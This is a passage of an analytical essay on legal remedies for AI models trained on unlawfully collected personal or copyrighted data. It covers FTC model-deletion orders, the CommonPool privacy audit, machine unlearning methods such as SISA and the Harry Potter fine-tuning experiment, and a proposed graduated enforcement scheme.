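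On the day Meador spoke, the FTC released a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that supports Lee's point about ownership. In 2014, OkCupid gave users' photos and demographic data to Clarifai, an AI company in which some OkCupid executives had invested. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai's founder had asked for the data to train facial recognition models. The FTC said the transfer violated OkCupid's privacy policy and the law against deceptive practices. The settlement required no payment or deletion, and an order for OkCupid to delete its own models would not have applied to Clarifai's.

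Clarifai deleted the models anyway. It certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had destroyed all 3 million photos, and on April 16 it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that it had also deleted any models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Trahan welcomed the news but said the agency should never have settled for less than deletion. By then nearly twelve years had passed since the transfer, and Clarifai would not tell Reuters how many models there had been or how long it had used them. Pressure can evidently get models deleted without an order, but here the deletion came too late to take away whatever Clarifai had earned from them.

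Texas also sought the remedy in a suit against Meta over biometric data, according to Wilf-Townsend, so state attorneys general have started to see it as an option. The *New York Times* has asked a federal court to order the destruction of OpenAI models that incorporate its articles. By early 2024, four of sixteen copyright complaints against makers of generative AI had made a similar request.

No court had ruled on model deletion when Wilf-Townsend published in 2025. The FTC obtained its deletion orders through settlements, so it did not have to defend the remedy before a judge. No statute specifically addresses model deletion. *AMG Capital Management* is probably not an obstacle, because the Supreme Court barred orders to repay past gains but left the FTC free to seek orders about future conduct. Deleting a model stops its future use and transfers no money. Wilf-Townsend makes this argument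 and cites Hutson and Winters in support.

The *Times* can rely on a more specific law, the Copyright Act, which allows a court to order the destruction of items used to make unlawful copies. Those items may include a model that reproduces newspaper stories. The court doesn't have to order this, though. It would ask whether the newspaper had suffered an injury that money can't repair, then weigh the hardship on each side and the public interest, including that of the many people who use ChatGPT for things unrelated to the *Times*.

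## Machine unlearning and graduated remedies

A court weighing those hardships would want to know whether a remedy short of destroying the model would work. Two of Hutson's later articles are relevant. One measures how much personal data ends up in a training set, and the other examines ways to remove that data from a trained model.

### The CommonPool audit

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examines DataComp CommonPool, the image collection Hutson described on the podcast. Its curators released it in 2023 as a table of 12.8 billion web links to images, each with a caption. Users run a program to download the images from the original websites. It's unclear whether commercial models use CommonPool, because companies often don't disclose their training data. But the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney were trained partly on LAION-5B, an earlier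 collection that overlaps substantially with CommonPool.

In April 2025 the team downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million entries, a thousandth of the total. About a fifth of the links no longer worked. The researchers used software to extract text from the images and flag possible names, card numbers and identity documents. Many of the flags were wrong, so they checked flagged images by eye before counting them.

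Of 3,770 keyword matches for résumés, 805 showed a legible résumé that wasn't obviously fake. For 168 of those, the team found a LinkedIn profile or similar page that matched on at least three details, such as job title and graduation year. That suggests about 168,000 such résumés in the full collection, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. Hutson's podcast figure of "upwards of 187,000" is within that range but well above its lower end. The true number is probably higher still, since the keyword search missed some résumés and the team left out people without a public profile.

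The sample also contained credit cards with their security codes, passports, and a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, whose caption gave the child's full name and condition. The curators had tried to protect people by blurring faces automatically. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 images and confirmed 854 with human faces where the curators' tool had found none. They estimated that the whole collection contains 100 to 119 million such images. Most of the missed faces are tiny, so the estimate overstates how many people a viewer could recognise, but some of the captions give names.

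The GDPR still protects personal data after someone puts it online, but California's and Oregon's privacy laws exempt "publicly available" information, including anything a company reasonably believes the person lawfully made public. Hong and colleagues argue that a company whose program scrapes billions of items can't form a reasonable belief about any one of them. They traced one person's social security number to a military document that an account in that person's name had posted on social media. CommonPool had collected it from a copy on a different site.

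They want state legislatures to narrow the exemption. Their draft would exclude scraped data from it unless the company could show that the person had posted the data without limiting the audience and had knowingly allowed unrestricted reuse. The website's terms would also have to permit scraping. Biometric data and children's data would never qualify.

The authors say this change "does not prohibit the use of public data outright", but it would come close to prohibiting AI training on scraped personal data. CommonPool's links date from 2014 to 2022, when few people posting a photograph could have knowingly agreed to such use. The authors are also inconsistent about how much the change is needed. They say in one place that CommonPool already falls outside the exemption, and in another that much of it could arguably qualify. The second view is the better reason to amend the law, because companies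 would certainly argue that such data qualifies.

A narrower exemption would restrict future collection but wouldn't change models developers have already trained. For those models, Hong and colleagues suggest machine unlearning and cite Lee's argument that deleting the whole model may be unnecessary.

### Retraining the model

In *Forget Me Not?* (2026), published in the Columbia Science and Technology Law Review, Hutson, Cedric Whitney and Jay Conrad consider what unlearning could do for privacy law. Whitney is at the University of California, Berkeley's School of Information, and Conrad is a doctoral student at UW School of Law. The article divides unlearning techniques into structural removal, approximate retraining and output suppression. More certain removal generally costs more.

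In structural removal, the developer takes the record out of the training data and trains the model again. The record then has no effect on the new model's behavior, but retraining a large model costs about as much as training it the first time.

Splitting the training data reduces the retraining needed to delete a record. Suppose a developer divides its data into 20 equal parts, trains a small model on each, and averages the models' answers. When someone asks for the deletion of a record in the seventh part, the developer removes it and retrains only that part's model, which takes about 5% of the original work. The other 19 models never used the record, so the guarantee of deletion is as strong as with full retraining. Computer scientists call the method SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated".

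The saving shrinks when many people request removal at once. If 20 requests fall at random across the 20 parts, they will affect about 13 parts on average (20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰)), and the developer will have to redo 64% of the work. With 100 requests, it will have to redo nearly all of it. The developer could use more parts, but each small model would then learn from less data. Hutson and colleagues cite a study in which removal took as little as 0.3% of the time of full retraining, with a slight loss of accuracy.

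A related design called ARCANE sorts the data by subject and trains a separate network on each group. In tests on image collections, it cut deletion time from nearly 45 minutes to about three. It works only if the developer keeps a precise record of which network used which data. Both methods also require the developer to plan the split before training, so neither can be used on a large model already trained in one piece.

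### The Harry Potter experiment

Approximate retraining adjusts a finished model's parameters to weaken the influence of the chosen data. To show how little computing this can take, Hutson cites *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), in which the Microsoft researchers Eldan and Russinovich tried to remove the Harry Potter books from Llama2-7b, a language model made by Meta. Training the model had taken more than 184,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Eldan and Russinovich reported that about one GPU-hour of further training removed its ability to recall the books.

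Eldan and Russinovich achieved this result with fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples. The podcast and *Forget Me Not?* mistakenly attribute it to Fisher scrubbing, which adds random noise to the parameters that matter most for the targeted data.

They first considered running training in reverse, by penalising the model each time it correctly predicted the next word of the books. But most words in a novel are ordinary language. If Harry introduces himself with "My name is", penalising the model for predicting "Harry" mainly damages its ability to complete an introduction. So they instead estimated what a model trained without the books would have predicted.

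They did this in two ways. First, they had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books and suggest neutral substitutes. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" became "Skyball". They ran the altered text through the original model and recorded its predictions. Second, they trained another copy of the model further on the books, to see which words became likelier. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and they lowered the scores of those words with this formula:

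generic score = original score − α × max(0, score after extra training − original score)

Here α is a positive number that sets the strength of the correction. If the extra training didn't raise a word's score, the formula doesn't change it. The researchers combined the two methods and fine-tuned the model to give the neutral predictions when given the books' original text.

Afterwards, the model completed a sentence about Harry Potter's two best friends with "a talking cat and a dragon". Its scores on seven standard tests fell by at most 2.3 percentage points.

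Later tests were less encouraging. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the altered model, when questioned in Russian, correctly identified Dumbledore as a character in J.K. Rowling's novels and Snape as a teacher at a school of magic. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) also concluded that removing the books was harder than reported. The fine-tuning had evidently left much of the information in place but made it harder to retrieve in English.

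The result may not apply to personal data either. The books are full of invented words that GPT-4 could pick out, while a résumé contains mostly ordinary ones. Eldan and Russinovich expected difficulty applying their technique to non-fiction.

### Output suppression and lasting traces

Output suppression leaves the data in the model but is meant to keep it out of the answers. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, give it a standing instruction not to reveal personal details, or pass its answers through a separate filter. Adding an instruction takes minutes and costs almost nothing, but users can often find wording that gets around it. Anyone with a copy of the parameters may be able to extract what a filter hides. A filter also has to recognise whatever it blocks, so a company might have to keep a person's address on file in order to suppress it. Hutson and colleagues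 say suppression doesn't satisfy a legal duty to erase data.

They also concede that stronger methods can leave what Li calls an algorithmic shadow. On the podcast, Hutson said that even SISA retraining could leave one. The deleted record can't be the source of that shadow, because the retrained model never used it, but the same facts may appear elsewhere in the training data. Of the 168 résumés the CommonPool team confirmed, 20 had duplicates across image-hosting sites. A developer could delete one copy, retrain perfectly, and still have a model trained on the other.

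Unlearning can expose the person it is supposed to protect. Someone with access to the model before and after a deletion can test the same record on both versions. If the older version makes a noticeably more confident prediction for that record, the record was probably in the training data and the developer has since removed it. Hutson and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which this comparison sometimes identified people more reliably than an attack on the original model alone. If a clinic had trained the model on its patients' files, the attacker would learn that the person had been a patient there.

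In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance, though they allow that it may help in limited ways. Their team of computer scientists and lawyers includes Solon Barocas, one of Hutson's co-authors on *Debiasing Desire*. They argue that people use "unlearning" for two different goals, removing data from a model and keeping content out of its answers, and that achieving one doesn't achieve the other. A developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man from the training data, retrain from scratch, and still have a model that draws something very like him. Filters can also fail, because they can't predict how people will use an answer that looks harmless.

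The Spider-Man example is less worrying for private individuals. A model can reconstruct a famous character from many other sources, but it can't infer a stranger's home address from general patterns. Removing every copy of the address would probably be enough, if the developer could find them all.

*Forget Me Not?* accepts most of these criticisms and thanks Bogen and Cooper for their help. The main difference is that Bogen and colleagues want policymakers to expect less from unlearning, while Hutson and colleagues want regulators to start ordering it.

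### The enforcement scheme

Hutson and colleagues propose that regulators choose among these techniques in proportion to the violation, using narrow remedies for narrow violations. During an investigation, the agency would find out what the training data contains and could order the company to stop training on suspect material. It would ask whether the company can remove one consumer's data from the model and, if not, why not. The company would have to document its removal methods, and the agency could run its own tests to see whether the model reveals personal data.

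A settlement would require the company to remove the data where feasible and delete the model where removal isn't feasible. It would specify acceptable techniques, set deadlines and require tests before and after removal. If the company missed a deadline, it would have to delete all or part of the model. Since many FTC orders last 20 years, the company might have to report each removal for that long.

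This scheme gives companies a reason to design models so that data can be removed later, because a company that can't remove the data loses the model. Under the FTC's Ring order, by contrast, technical infeasibility could excuse a company from deleting a model.

The scheme also gives companies a reason to exaggerate. A company that might lose its model will want to claim that removal is feasible and already done, probably by the cheapest technique the order allows. Hutson and colleagues would allow targeted fine-tuning, the method that left Harry Potter available in Russian. The scheme therefore depends on verification, yet they concede that researchers have no agreed test for whether unlearning is complete.

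Their best answer is split training, because an auditor can repeat the retraining and check that the parameters match. But they acknowledge that an attacker who can compare the model before and after retraining may work out whose data the company removed. A regulator could require the company to keep the old version confidential, but that won't help if the public has already downloaded it.

The orders would also cover derived models. Developers use large models to train smaller ones and build products, and removing data from the original model doesn't change these. Hutson and colleagues would make the company list its derived models and repair or retrain each one. They cite the Everalbum order as support, but it required Everalbum to delete its own models. It's harder to see how a company could repair models its customers own, which is the ownership problem Lee raised about deletion.

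This position is more moderate than the one Hutson took with Winters in 2024. *Forget Me Not?* keeps deletion as a fallback for when unlawful data runs through the whole model, the company can't separate it from the rest, or the company fails to comply. It calls deleting a model over one person's data among billions "extreme and arguably disproportionate". This is essentially Wilf-Townsend's criticism, and the paper also adopts his view that the remedy should depend partly on whether the company misused the data deliberately.

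Hutson still supports deletion, which he called "a rather important remedy" on UW School of Law's podcast. He presented unlearning there as a way for companies to avoid it. Unlearning, the milder remedy, therefore works best when companies take the threat of deletion seriously. They have less reason to do so now that the FTC has become reluctant to order deletion, unless state attorneys general take over.

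### Who should bear the burden

Hutson said on the podcast that conversations with the offices of those attorneys general inspired much of the article. Companies often tell them that removing data from a model is technically impossible, like taking a grain of flour out of a baked cake. He replied that researchers have published a range of methods, at different costs, and that companies "can't simply throw their hands up". He also discussed the subject in an interview for IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. Bracy's *On privacy and machine unlearning* introduces the interview by describing the techniques as useful to both practitioners and regulators.

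His reply to the companies is correct but incomplete. A developer can always retrain without a record it has identified, so "impossible" often means "expensive". But no current method is both cheap and certain for a large model trained in one piece, and a company can truthfully say so. A stronger answer is that the company chose to build the model that way and should bear the cost.

Even good unlearning tools would not help people who never ask for deletion. Hutson pointed out that even he, a privacy lawyer, doesn't know which AI companies have trained on his data. He might have to send requests to a thousand companies. People whose data is in CommonPool face the same problem, since everyone who downloads the collection gets a separate copy and may train a separate model on it. A company that receives a request may also be unable to find one person's photographs among billions of images.

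He therefore prefers "substantive red lines", meaning firm legal limits on what companies may collect. He mentioned Maryland's privacy law, which lets companies collect only the data they need for a given purpose, and repeated the proposal to narrow the exemption for public data. Such limits would protect people who never learn that a company has their data, but would come too late for anyone whose data is already in a model. Companies that trained models before the limits took effect would also keep an advantage over later competitors unless regulators made them remove the data.
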